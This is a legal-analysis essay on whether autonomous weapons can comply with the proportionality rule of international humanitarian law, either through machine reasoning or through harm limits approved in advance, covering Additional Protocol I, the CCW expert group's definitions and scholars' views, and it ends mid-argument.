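# Replacing Human Judgement of Proportionality in Attack: Machine Reasoning and Rules Approved in Advance

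## The proportionality rule and the two proposals for replacing human judgement

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, is the body of treaty and customary rules that binds the parties to a war. It forbids attackers from ever aiming at civilians. Its proportionality rule also forbids an attack on a military target if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. This harm is the death, injury or damage that an attack causes to civilians without aiming at them. Lawyers call it incidental harm, and soldiers usually call it "collateral damage". Some attacks that kill civilians are therefore lawful, so someone has to decide for each attack how much civilian harm would be excessive.

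Until now that somebody has been a person, such as a commander or a pilot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so there may be no person looking at the target when it strikes. Lawyers, philosophers and roboticists have discussed two ways of still satisfying the rule. Either the machine reasons about proportionality as a commander would, or a commander approves in advance the rules that the machine will apply.

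### The text of the rule

The main treaty source for the proportionality rule is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack as indiscriminate if it "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects or a combination of these that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that fails this test. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm would be excessive. This duty continues after the decision to launch, so it is hard to meet with a weapon that cannot be recalled.

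An attack that passes the proportionality test may still be unlawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states in the report of its expert meeting on proportionality (2018) that incidental harm is lawful only if the attackers took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it and did not expect it to be excessive. If a commander could have spared two civilians by waiting an hour, without losing any military advantage, the importance of the target does not make their deaths lawful.

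According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey had never signed. These states are bound by the customary version of the rule. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, state it in the Protocol's terms and conclude from state practice that it applies in both international and non-international conflicts. An American or Israeli legal adviser therefore starts from essentially the same test as a French one.

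Criminal liability has a higher threshold. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, covers a person who intentionally launches an attack knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct overall military advantage" that the attacker foresees. In the lecture *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(iv)*, Dahl (2017), a former Judge Advocate General of Norway, lists severe, widespread and long-term environmental damage among the harms that count. *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* points out that the drafters took the Protocol's wording and added "clearly" and "overall". These additions make attackers harder to prosecute. An attack can therefore breach the Protocol without being a crime under the Statute, so a weapons reviewer who asks only whether the harm would be "clearly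 excessive" is applying the wrong test.

### Judging by what was known beforehand

Because the rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated", a court judges an attack on the information available before it took place. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) did this in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the forces around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. The judges asked whether someone reasonably well informed, placed in the attacker's position and using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, usually called the reasonable commander standard, the question is what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from that information.

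The proportionality of an attack is judged without hindsight. The ICTY's summary of *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) records Germany's statement, on ratifying the Protocol, that a decision must be judged on the information the person had at the time. The outcome therefore cannot prove a breach if it is bad, or excuse one if it is militarily useful. In one of the shellings before the court, half of the victims turned out to be soldiers, but the judges still found that the attack, when planned, was clearly expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

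An attacker may have only seconds to reconsider a strike, as happened during the 1999 Kosovo war. On 12 April a NATO aircraft released a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train ran onto the bridge while the bomb was in the air. The crew then released a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, which hit parts of the train as well. At least ten people died. The ICTY committee that reviewed the NATO bombing considered the bridge a legitimate target. NATO's commander said the crew saw the train less than a second before the first bomb hit. A German critic's technical report argued for a longer interval, but even on its figures the committee concluded that the crew in all probability had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react. It did not find a sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb. The crew released the second after realising what the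 first had hit, and the committee members disagreed about whether this involved an element of recklessness, but they agreed not to recommend an investigation.

### The three parts of the assessment

A commander who applies the rule must estimate the harm, assess the military advantage and judge whether the harm is excessive. Zając (2023), in *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, follows the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso in dividing the assessment this way. Zając is a philosopher writing about ethics, but he starts from the legal wording, and the division fits the law just as well.

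The harm estimate is a forecast of the incidental harm from using a given weapon against a given target at a given place and time. Militaries call this collateral damage estimation and already use software for it. They might estimate, for example, whether a block of flats will stand if a 2,000-pound bomb destroys the bridge next to it. The forecast also has to include harm beyond the blast. If the same bomb knocks out a power station, people may die days later because they could not call an ambulance. Zając includes such deaths on ethical grounds and concedes that some lawyers read the law more narrowly. In its 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC includes them as a matter of law, without limit of time or distance, provided that they were reasonably foreseeable.

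Military advantage is the concrete and direct gain that the attacker anticipates. The ICRC takes "concrete and direct" to mean substantial and relatively close, which rules out speculative benefits. An object's value depends on the circumstances. One tank among hundreds may matter little until it blocks the road that a major offensive is about to use. The value also depends in part on the commander's plan, though Zając would hold this valuation, too, to the standard of the reasonable commander, so that an irrational attachment to a useless hill cannot justify deaths. States have long disagreed about whether to assess advantage strike by strike or across a wider attack. Several, including Germany and the United Kingdom, count the advantage of the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for a concerted operation with defined limits. When an attacker sends autonomous weapons against enemy radars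 as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system, each strike may be valued as part of that assault, but unrelated strikes have to be justified individually.

The remaining step is the excessiveness judgement, in which the attacker weighs the expected incidental harm against the military advantage. It has no agreed unit of measurement. Wright (2012) describes asking a panel at an April 2007 training course for US Army lawyers whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" means. The panellists, an Israeli military planner, an ICRC legal adviser and a prominent American commentator, gave answers ranging from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was merely "unreasonable". But Zając thinks reasonable people would nearly always call a hundred civilian deaths excessive for one tank, and in most circumstances would not call one death excessive. The law allows competent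 commanders to differ over the wide range between those numbers.

Different people can do the three parts. A commander routinely relies on a harm estimate from analysts or their software, and this does not make the commander's judgement less valid. Both proposals for autonomous weapons depend on being able to separate the parts in this way, although how much of each part a machine can do is disputed.

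### Activation, target profiles and an example

The ICRC uses "activation" for the point after which an autonomous weapon needs no further human act to select and strike a target. The weapon then compares its sensor readings with a target profile, a stored description such as a radar signature, a heat pattern or the shape of a type of vehicle, and applies force when the two match. By this definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. Some ship-defence guns in certain modes also qualify, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. Governments do not all define autonomy in this way, and how a person's prior approval affects a weapon's classification is debatable.

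Militaries currently tend to use such weapons against missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians and with an operator supervising. Judging strikes in advance becomes harder when they relax those conditions, because the person who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object it will strike or exactly where and when. The ICRC concludes that this person must be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, would be lawful.

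An invented example makes the problem concrete. A loitering weapon searches a sector of 100 square kilometres for three hours, looking for mobile air-defence launchers. Its target profile combines the launcher's radar signature with the outline of the vehicle. Suppose there are two launchers in the sector. One stands in open country, where a strike would expose a single civilian to a 10 per cent risk of death. The other is parked beside a village, where a strike would expose ten civilians to a risk of 40 per cent each. The expected number of deaths is the sum of the individual risks:

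- open country: 1 × 0.10 = 0.1 expected deaths
- beside the village: 10 × 0.40 = 4 expected deaths

Expected deaths are an average, so different risks can produce the same figure. If the ten villagers' fates are independent, the chance that at least one dies is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. If they are all sheltering in one building that will either collapse or hold, there is a 40 per cent chance that all ten die and a 60 per cent chance that none do. The expected number of deaths is 4 in both cases. The example leaves out injuries and damaged houses, which a real harm estimate would have to include.

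Both launchers match the target profile in signature and outline, so a weapon that only matches profiles would strike either. Something other than profile matching is needed to take the village into account.

### The two proposals

Under machine reasoning, the weapon's software does all three parts of the assessment at the time of the strike. If it found the launcher beside the village, it would forecast the 4 deaths, work out what destroying the launcher is worth at that stage of the battle, and conclude whether the harm is excessive. The appeal is that the decision would rest on current facts. Zając reports that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the legal scholar Jeroen van den Boogaard have both considered machines that learn to imitate human proportionality judgements. Zając does not believe this will work unless the software has human-level intelligence and a general understanding of the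 world, but some lawyers who write about autonomous weapons disagree.

Under advance approval, people still do the weighing, but they do it before the weapon is activated. A commander decides how valuable a target or class of targets is and sets a harm limit, the greatest expected incidental harm that a strike on it may cause. The weapon only estimates the harm and compares it with the limit. Zając, who defends a version of this, calls it a "price tag" approach, in which commanders would decide every few days how many civilian lives the destruction of, say, a tank is worth in a given sector. In the launcher example, any limit between 0.1 and 4 expected deaths would allow the strike in open country and stop the one beside the village. Choosing a limit within that range requires a judgement about excessiveness, which the commander has to make without having seen either launcher.

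### Why militaries might want either

The simplest alternative is for the weapon to send its harm estimate to a commander, wait for an answer and act on it. Zając agrees that this is the best course wherever communications allow. The case for doing without it rests on situations where the enemy has cut or jammed the link, or where the fighting moves too fast for anyone to answer. In his account, these situations are also the chief reasons for deploying autonomous weapons.

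Human fallibility is another argument for replacing human judgement. Zając cites legal scholars who find that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of their preferred moves and to value their own troops' lives above those of enemy civilians. He adds the plausible example of a pilot with a fixed harm limit who wants the mission to go ahead and may lower the harm estimate until it fits, perhaps without noticing. Software has no such wish, but Zając accepts that it can be biased in other ways, and it is at least familiar how people behave when they have only seconds to decide.

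The argument from speed has a legal weakness. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot in itself excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. Human intervention is one of those precautions, and it is impossible when a weapon acts too fast. If a slower weapon supervised by a person could feasibly do the same job with less harm to civilians, the attacker may be obliged to use it.

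## Whether a weapon is still autonomous when a person has approved its rules

One objection, which applies whatever the harm limits are, is that no weapon can be autonomous and also have its strikes approved in advance. People usually describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. According to the objection, a commander who really approves the rules for a weapon's strikes has intervened in its targeting, so the weapon is not autonomous. An autonomous weapon would therefore have no real human approval for what it strikes, and advance approval could never make it comply with the proportionality rule.

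The objection depends on whether "without human intervention" means that nobody intervenes at any stage, or only that nobody intervenes after activation. A commander might set a harm limit at nine o'clock, launch the weapon at ten and leave it to find and strike a target at eleven. Under the second meaning, the weapon is autonomous for its whole flight, even though it applies a limit that a person chose.

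### No intervention at all, or none after activation

Few weapons, if any, would count as autonomous if the term required that no human be involved at any stage. Engineers build the weapon, and somebody loads the target profile, chooses the search area and launches it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. Militaries have automated particular tasks in choosing targets, such as searching surveillance video for vehicles, but not the whole process, even at headquarters, where they have the most data and computing power. The most often cited example of complete autonomy is the reported use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions in Libya in March 2020. Sari points out that the UN panel's account, even if accurate, does not establish that the weapons did the earlier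 work of developing and validating targets.

Some governments have nevertheless taken positions close to the "no intervention at all" reading. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China would prohibit only "unacceptable" systems, those without meaningful human involvement. That wording leaves open whether a harm limit set the day before counts as meaningful involvement. If it does, any weapon whose rules a person approved in advance might fall outside the ban.

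The United Kingdom reached nearly the same result in 2018 by reading "select" narrowly. According to Sari, it gave the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles. The UK held that Phalanx can detect targets using parameters its controller sets, but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. On that view, people still select the targets when they write the rules. The ICRC, by contrast, counts such guns as autonomous.

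An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), considers a sentry gun that a commander can switch on and off and that fires at any moving object within a given area. The entry classes the gun as fully autonomous because, once switched on, it selects and engages targets by itself. Entering a harm limit before switching it on would not change that. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament monitors at Reaching Critical Will, records a question for diplomats about whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". The question would make no sense if earlier control meant the system was no longer autonomous.

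### The definitions

The governing text in the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as a system which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The word "further" presupposes that somebody has already intervened. The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Sari quotes both definitions from the version of 25 January 2023 and treated that version as current in August 2026. The wording may change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions do need an update.

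The 2026 edition of the ICRC's position paper defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". The ICRC applies that phrase only to what happens "after initial activation by a human", so its condition is the same as the American one, even though it omits the word "further".

The newest definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN body that has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026 the Group adopted by consensus a report that sets out elements of a possible international instrument. Paragraph 25, which Sari quotes in the EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon combined with technological components, all "operating together". The system must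 be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and of causing "loss of life" in doing so, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

This formula does not mention activation. A July 2024 draft, which the disarmament group Article 36 annotated in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a weapon that, "after activation, can select and engage a target". A September 2025 draft still had "once activated". Even without those words, the formula's reference to a person "operating the system" makes it difficult to read "without intervention" as covering the weapon's whole life. An engineer who wrote the target profile last year is not operating the weapon, and neither is a commander who set a harm limit last week.

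The phrase "operating together" also matters for weapons reviews. Earlier drafts referred to functionally integrated components, and the Group's Chair said that the new words mean the same thing. Sari doubts this, since a sensor, a computer and a weapon can work together for one strike without anyone having designed them as a unit. Under advance approval, a server far from the weapon might produce the harm estimate. On Sari's reading, that server could count as part of the weapon system and so need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

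None of these definitions determines whether the proportionality rule applies. The phrase "loss of life", read literally, excludes a weapon used only against unmanned equipment, but the rule still covers any civilians or civilian property that the weapon is expected to harm.

### "Identify and/or select"

The Group repeatedly changed the verbs in the drafts that became paragraph 25. The table follows Sari's history of those drafts, except that the July 2024 wording comes from Article 36's copy.

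| Date | What the system does | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" | Autonomy in any one function is enough |
| 26 July 2024 | "select and engage" | Applies after activation |
| 28 August 2024 | "identify, select and engage", or support these tasks | Three verbs joined by "and" |
| 8 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Either of two functions, plus engagement |
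| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage" | The Chair explains that "select" includes identifying |
| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | "Identify" returns, with a new sub-paragraph 1A |
| 5 June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | 1A excludes systems whose specific target people determine |
| 4 September 2026 | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "Capable of" replaces "can" |

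Joining the verbs with "and" narrows the definition, because a system has to perform every function to count. In early 2025 the delegations that preferred "and" worried about regulating weapons that armed forces already use lawfully, while those that wanted "and/or" worried about loopholes. Some on the "and" side cited the 2019 conclusion as their authority, although it uses "or". The Dutch mission in Geneva, in its briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, listed the treatment of existing defensive systems and the role of the operator among the controversial points.

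For advance approval, the difficulty is that people do some of the identifying. Sari finds at least five senses of "identify" in the Group's debates:

- detecting that something is there
- confirming that it is the intended target
- matching it to a stored profile
- drawing up the profile beforehand
- classifying the target in law as a military objective

Under advance approval, people draw up the target profile and decide that the type of target is military. If "identify" referred to either of those tasks, the weapon would not be identifying its targets. A definition that joins its verbs with "and" would then exclude the weapon, because it covers only weapons that perform every task listed. The opening objection would be correct, but only because of how the definition was worded.

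To get around this, the ICRC suggested in September 2025 defining identification as scanning for potential targets and matching them to a predetermined profile. The Group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), restored the verb "identify" without that definition. Sari would prefer to return to "select and engage", with "select" also covering identification, and to ask which selection tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the system. That question is more useful to a reviewer than the choice between "and" and "or", because even an autonomous weapon depends on selections that people made earlier.

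### The exclusion in sub-paragraph 1A

Under sub-paragraph 1A of the June 2026 draft, a system is not excluded from the definition just because a human has designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. A weapon can therefore still be autonomous when a person has approved a type of target in advance, and presumably also when they have approved a harm limit.

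The Chair added a further sentence in March 2026 and had reworded it by June. It excludes a system when "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" have themselves determined "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system".

The exclusion was still in the draft report when the Group met for its final session. In a UN transcript of 31 August 2026, Nigeria supports paragraph 25, including sub-paragraphs (a) to (c), and agrees with the Chair's proposal to put "specific" before "group of targets". In another transcript from the session, a delegation objects to adding "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion. These exchanges do not show whether the exclusion survived into the adopted report, or in what form, so anyone relying on it should check the final text, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

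Both amendments would affect advance approval. Without the extra "specific", a commander who approved strikes on "all launchers in the sector" could claim to have determined a group of targets, and the weapon would fall outside the definition because of a description alone. With the extra word, the group would more naturally mean particular objects, such as three launchers that a drone has just filmed.

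The words about the moment of engagement would make the exclusion harder to use. Suppose a commander chooses the launcher beside the village and sends a loitering weapon to strike it whenever the sensors get a clear view. The objecting delegation held that a human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. That is reasonable if the issue is whether the launcher is a military object, but less convincing for proportionality, because the commander has not chosen when the weapon will strike. The expected deaths might be 4 at noon, when the villagers may be at home, and almost none at three, when they may be in distant fields.

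### The dilemma that remains

Under most definitions, a weapon can still be autonomous when a person has approved its rules. If a commander studies one particular launcher and approves a strike on it, a person has judged that strike, but the weapon is not autonomous under those definitions. If the commander instead approves strikes on any launcher where the expected harm is at most one death, the weapon is autonomous, but the machine has to apply the rule. It must work out whether the object is a launcher, who is nearby and whether the expected harm exceeds the limit.

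More careful drafting cannot remove the dilemma, because a rule written for a type of object still has to be applied to a particular one. In Sari's example, deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class does not settle whether the object the sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. Similarly, a weapon applying a harm limit still has to estimate how many people are in the nearest house.

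This dilemma does not rule out advance approval. A commander who accepts at most one expected death for destroying a launcher has judged in general terms what harm would be excessive, and the machine only has to estimate the expected deaths and compare them with that limit. An approval to strike any launcher "unless the harm would be excessive" would leave the whole judgement to the machine, even though a person had signed the approval. A reviewer can test an approval by asking whether two people who agreed on all the facts would have to reach the same answer from its rules. Whether the law lets a machine apply even a precise rule, and whether a judgement made hours earlier still counts, are separate questions.

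### Three cases

A missile that a crew fires at a launcher they have already chosen is the easiest to classify. The US directive classes it as semi-autonomous, and the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a predefined target. The June 2026 exclusion would also apply to it. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, can use its seeker to hit a known radar more accurately, but the crew has still selected the radar and can weigh the harm around it.

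The same missile can move into another category if the crew uses it differently. Some missiles lock on only after launch, and Sari notes that if the crew widens the release settings so that the seeker may acquire any member of a class within a search area, the missile begins to select targets autonomously. The test in paragraph 25 is what a system is "capable of", whereas the exclusion depends on who determined the target in the particular attack. A missile that can be used in both ways may therefore meet the opening formula every time, and only the exclusion would exempt it when the crew picks the target. Armed forces with many such missiles would be worst affected if the adopted report omitted the exclusion.

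A weapon sent to find any hostile radar is autonomous under all three definitions. The Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, flies to a set area and circles while it searches for radar emissions. It compares each signal with a stored library of known air-defence systems, dives at the radar if the signal matches, and aborts the attack if the radar stops emitting. People have approved the library and the area without needing to know where the radar is, but the weapon finds the particular radar and commits to the attack. The sequence Sari describes does not include an estimate of harm. A commander who wants to limit civilian harm must do so by choosing the area, time and library, for example by keeping the search area well away from villages.

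A system instructed to find and attack several types of target is also autonomous, and it has more to decide because it may have to rank targets it detects at the same time. Suppose that a commander allows up to 2 expected deaths for a launcher and up to 0.2 for a supply lorry. A weapon with one warhead finds a launcher with an estimate of 1.5 expected deaths and a lorry with an estimate of 0.1. Both strikes are within their limits, so the limits do not determine which one to carry out. Article 57(3) of the Protocol requires an attacker who can choose between military objectives offering a similar military advantage to attack the one expected to endanger civilians least. To apply this rule, the machine would need an assessment of whether the lorry and the launcher offer a similar advantage that day. Unless the commander has supplied the ranking, the machine has to value the targets itself,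 and the choice then depends partly on machine reasoning as well as on advance approval.

An approval can also be so loose that it specifies little more than an area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. A person chose that area, but choosing an area gives the drones no limit on civilian harm to apply. That choice could satisfy the proportionality rule only if the person had good grounds to expect few or no civilians there.

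### The nominal click

The definitions also give militaries a reason to add a person in name only. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft of the report would bar states from using lethal autonomous weapons where they cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. It would also require states to ensure human judgement and control, as well as realistic testing. The ICRC therefore urged states not to narrow paragraph 25, which it called workable. A system outside that paragraph would not have to meet the additional requirements, though it would remain subject to existing law.

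Suppose the launcher-hunting weapon shows an operator a picture and an approval button, and the operator always presses the button within two seconds. A person has still intervened after activation. If "select" means final approval, this rubber-stamping is enough to take the system outside the definition. Sari reports this as an objection to joining the verbs with "and".

Sari considers the concern valid and thinks a broad reading of "select" would address it, presumably because the machine would still have done most of the selecting. This is probably not enough, because paragraph 25 also requires that no human operating the system intervenes, and pressing a button is an intervention however broadly one reads the verbs. To solve the problem, a definition would have to describe the quality of the intervention. China's criterion of meaningful involvement does that, but "meaningful" would also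 need to be defined.

The Stockholm research institute SIPRI points out that the Group's draft characterisation would not cover AI decision-support systems, which inform human targeting decisions and which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The same recognition and harm-estimation software could therefore fall inside or outside the definition, depending on whether a person has to approve the attack.

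The proportionality rule requires the same thing whether or not an operator clicks to approve the attack. An operator who has two seconds and sees only the outline of a launcher has not weighed the harm to the village. A commander who spent an hour the day before setting a harm limit may have done much more of that weighing, even though the commander's weapon is autonomous and the operator's is not.

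## Whether the law reserves the judgement to people

Even if a machine could weigh civilian harm against military advantage as well as any commander, letting it do so might be unlawful. If the law reserves this judgement to people, using a weapon that makes the judgement itself is unlawful however well it reasons, and relying on rules approved in advance is lawful only if the person who approved them made the judgement. If the law requires only a sound assessment, no matter who or what makes it, both proposals could be lawful.

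### Who must act under Article 57

Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I places the proportionality duty, along with the duties to verify the target and minimise incidental harm, on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in ordinary English means people.

Other parts of the text do not specify who must act. Article 57(2)(b) provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" in certain circumstances, and Article 57(2) opens with "the following precautions shall be taken". William Boothby, whom Sari cites, concludes that the provision is "agnostic" about whether a human being takes the precautions. This argument is stronger for the duty to cancel than for the assessment before launch, because sub-paragraph (a) specifies who must make that assessment.

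Sari also relies on the equally authentic French text, which refers to "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque". In his view, unlike the English and Spanish wording, these words are not confined to natural persons. This gives his argument little support, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty's terms are presumed to mean the same in every authentic language, and the meaning that fits all three versions is that the duty falls on people. That reading leaves open what those people may use to carry out the duty.

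States once disagreed about which people the article covers. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out its duties. State practice has since extended these duties to lower ranks. The British manual applies them to anyone with discretion in how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. For an autonomous weapon, that would cover the commander who sets a harm limit and a junior operator who is allowed to choose the search area. It probably would not cover an engineer who wrote the software years earlier, because the engineer planned no particular attack.

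### The case for reservation

The ICRC argues that the law can operate only through human decisions, because states and armed groups are abstract entities. It concludes that commanders and combatants must determine whether their attacks are lawful, and that this task "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person has to judge whether the attack is lawful and whether the technical processes are good enough for that attack.

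Sari objects that nobody can cleanly separate the technical from the legal, because a machine that matches a radar signal against a stored profile is already doing part of the verification that Article 57 requires. The criticism is fair for target identification, but the line is easier to draw for proportionality. Forecasting how many people a blast will kill is largely technical, while deciding whether that number is excessive is the legal determination. On this view, the ICRC's position would rule out machine reasoning, but not obviously a machine that applies a harm limit chosen by a person, provided the person had good reason to trust its estimates.

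Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016). According to Sari, they argue that the law of armed conflict requires attackers to exercise discretion, that automated systems cannot do so, and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. Public law in many countries similarly requires officials with discretion to consider the case in front of them rather than settle every case beforehand by a rigid policy. Applied to targeting, such a rule would count against advance approval as much as against machine reasoning, because a commander who sets a harm limit in advance settles later strikes without seeing their circumstances. Commanders already issue rules of engagement that decide classes of cases in advance, but soldiers applying those rules can still hold fire for a reason nobody foresaw, unlike a weapon that only applies a fixed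 limit.

In *Proportionality assessments under IHL* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015), Sebastian Wuschka points out that the reasonable commander standard leaves commanders a range of acceptable answers, and asks how a machine could choose among them. Nobody can program a response to every situation, and values fixed in advance for each type of target would not reflect the difference between a senior leader and an ordinary soldier, or the state of the wider war. Others have suggested letting the machine pick at random from the acceptable answers, since human commanders also differ. Wuschka rejects that because Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing. Human commanders, he argues, choose within the range by using their conscience, which machines lack.

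Wuschka cites the Martens Clause for legal support, an old provision that protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. This support is weak because the clause, as it appears in the Protocol, applies to cases that the Protocol and other agreements do not cover, and the Protocol has a proportionality rule. Most of his other reasons concern what machines can do. If software could take proper account of a leader's importance and the state of the war, only the appeal to conscience would remain.

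According to Sari, Sadjad Soltanzadeh argues in *Normative Reasoning and Military AI* (2026) that respect for legal norms is an inalienable obligation, so it is logically impossible to delegate it to a machine, however capable. This is convincing about the obligation itself, but a person can keep an obligation while a machine does the work of meeting it. Taxpayers who are allowed to use software to complete a return, for example, still owe the tax and answer for the mistakes. Soltanzadeh's conclusion needs the further claim that respecting the proportionality rule means weighing the lives oneself. That claim is more plausible for killing than for tax, but it does not appear in Article 57.

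### The case for leaving the means open

Sari argues mainly that Article 57 identifies who owes the duty without restricting the instruments they may use. He cites two other lawyers in support. Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a person rather than software complete any step of the targeting process. Marco Sassòli accepts that the rules address only human beings, but thinks planners may be far from the attack in time and place if they define the parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them. This condition is much like advance approval.

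Some of the Protocol's words seem to describe a human state of mind. Damian Copeland's example is "doubt". If an attacker is in doubt whether a house or school has a military use, the law presumes that it does not. Sari replies that a machine applies this presumption if it withholds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Whether a reasonable commander would accept that level is then a question about the programming. The proportionality rule uses similar words, "expected" and "anticipated", and by the same reasoning a computer's forecast could supply the expectation. "Excessive" is harder to treat this way, because a forecast of four deaths, however confident, does not establish that four is too many.

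Even on Sari's reading, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so if a person can feasibly check it with more confidence than the machine, that person must take part, other things being equal. If the launcher is parked and the data link works, the commander should look at the picture. If the link is down and the launcher will fire and drive off within a minute, the attacker may lose the whole military advantage by waiting, and Sari would let a sufficiently capable machine do all the verification. He is more cautious about proportionality, reporting near-universal agreement that it is among the hardest rules to apply and that present AI systems lack the sophistication for its value judgements. His argument therefore removes a legal bar to delegation without showing that any existing machine could make the proportionality judgement.

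Critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his anger. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller uses decades of psychological research to argue that no such soldier exists. In Bruce Perrin and colleagues' 1993 study of air-defence decisions, experienced tactical officers showed the same biases as novice trainees. Heller adds that people who supervise machines tend to accept whatever the computer proposes, even when warned to check it.

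None of this settles what the law requires, since legal systems give verdicts to juries without supposing that jurors are free of bias. Heller's own proposal also keeps people in an important role. He would replace human control during the fighting with "meaningful human certification", in which people choose a lawful target or class of targets beforehand, away from the battle and with time to think, and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. He also insists that autonomous weapons decide nothing, because they only execute targeting rules that people have programmed. Both points support advance approval more than they support letting a machine work out for itself what is excessive.

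In Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), Rebecca Crootof defends autonomous weapons but leaves the proportionality judgement to people. She agrees with Wuschka that the AI of the time could not do the weighing, but argues that it does not need to, because the system is a weapon rather than a commander. In her view, the person who authorises its deployment makes the assessment, and the reasonable commander standard applies to that decision. For example, someone who launches a Harpy knows that it will attack only radars that fit its parameters, within a certain area and time, and can judge beforehand whether any such strike would be disproportionate.

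Crootof and the ICRC are usually on opposite sides of this debate, but they set almost the same requirement, that a person judge every possible strike before the weapon is activated. They disagree about how often this is possible. Crootof wrote in 2015 that armed forces were already using such weapons lawfully, though she would not authorise long-range unsupervised missions or use in unknown territory. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine the weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects.

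Rieke Arendt disagreed with Crootof on one point in a reply also titled *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015). Arendt argues that if a machine has its own margin of appreciation, the final assessment falls to the machine and not to the commander. In Arendt's terms, an automated system always answers input *a* with output *b*, while an autonomous one may answer with *b*, *c* or *d*. The Harpy would then be merely automated, though the ICRC and the US directive would class it differently. Machines cannot owe legal duties, so it is odd to say that the assessment "falls to" one. But the distinction helps show where the judgement is made. A machine given a fixed harm limit has no margin in deciding what is excessive, while one told only to avoid excessive harm has a wide margin.

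### Whether strict reservation would outlaw every autonomous weapon

Sari's most serious charge against the ICRC is that its position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Only people may make the legal determinations that Article 57 requires.
2. Those determinations concern the particular object under attack, not its type.
3. When a person activates an autonomous weapon, nobody has yet picked out that object.
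4. After activation, no person intervenes.

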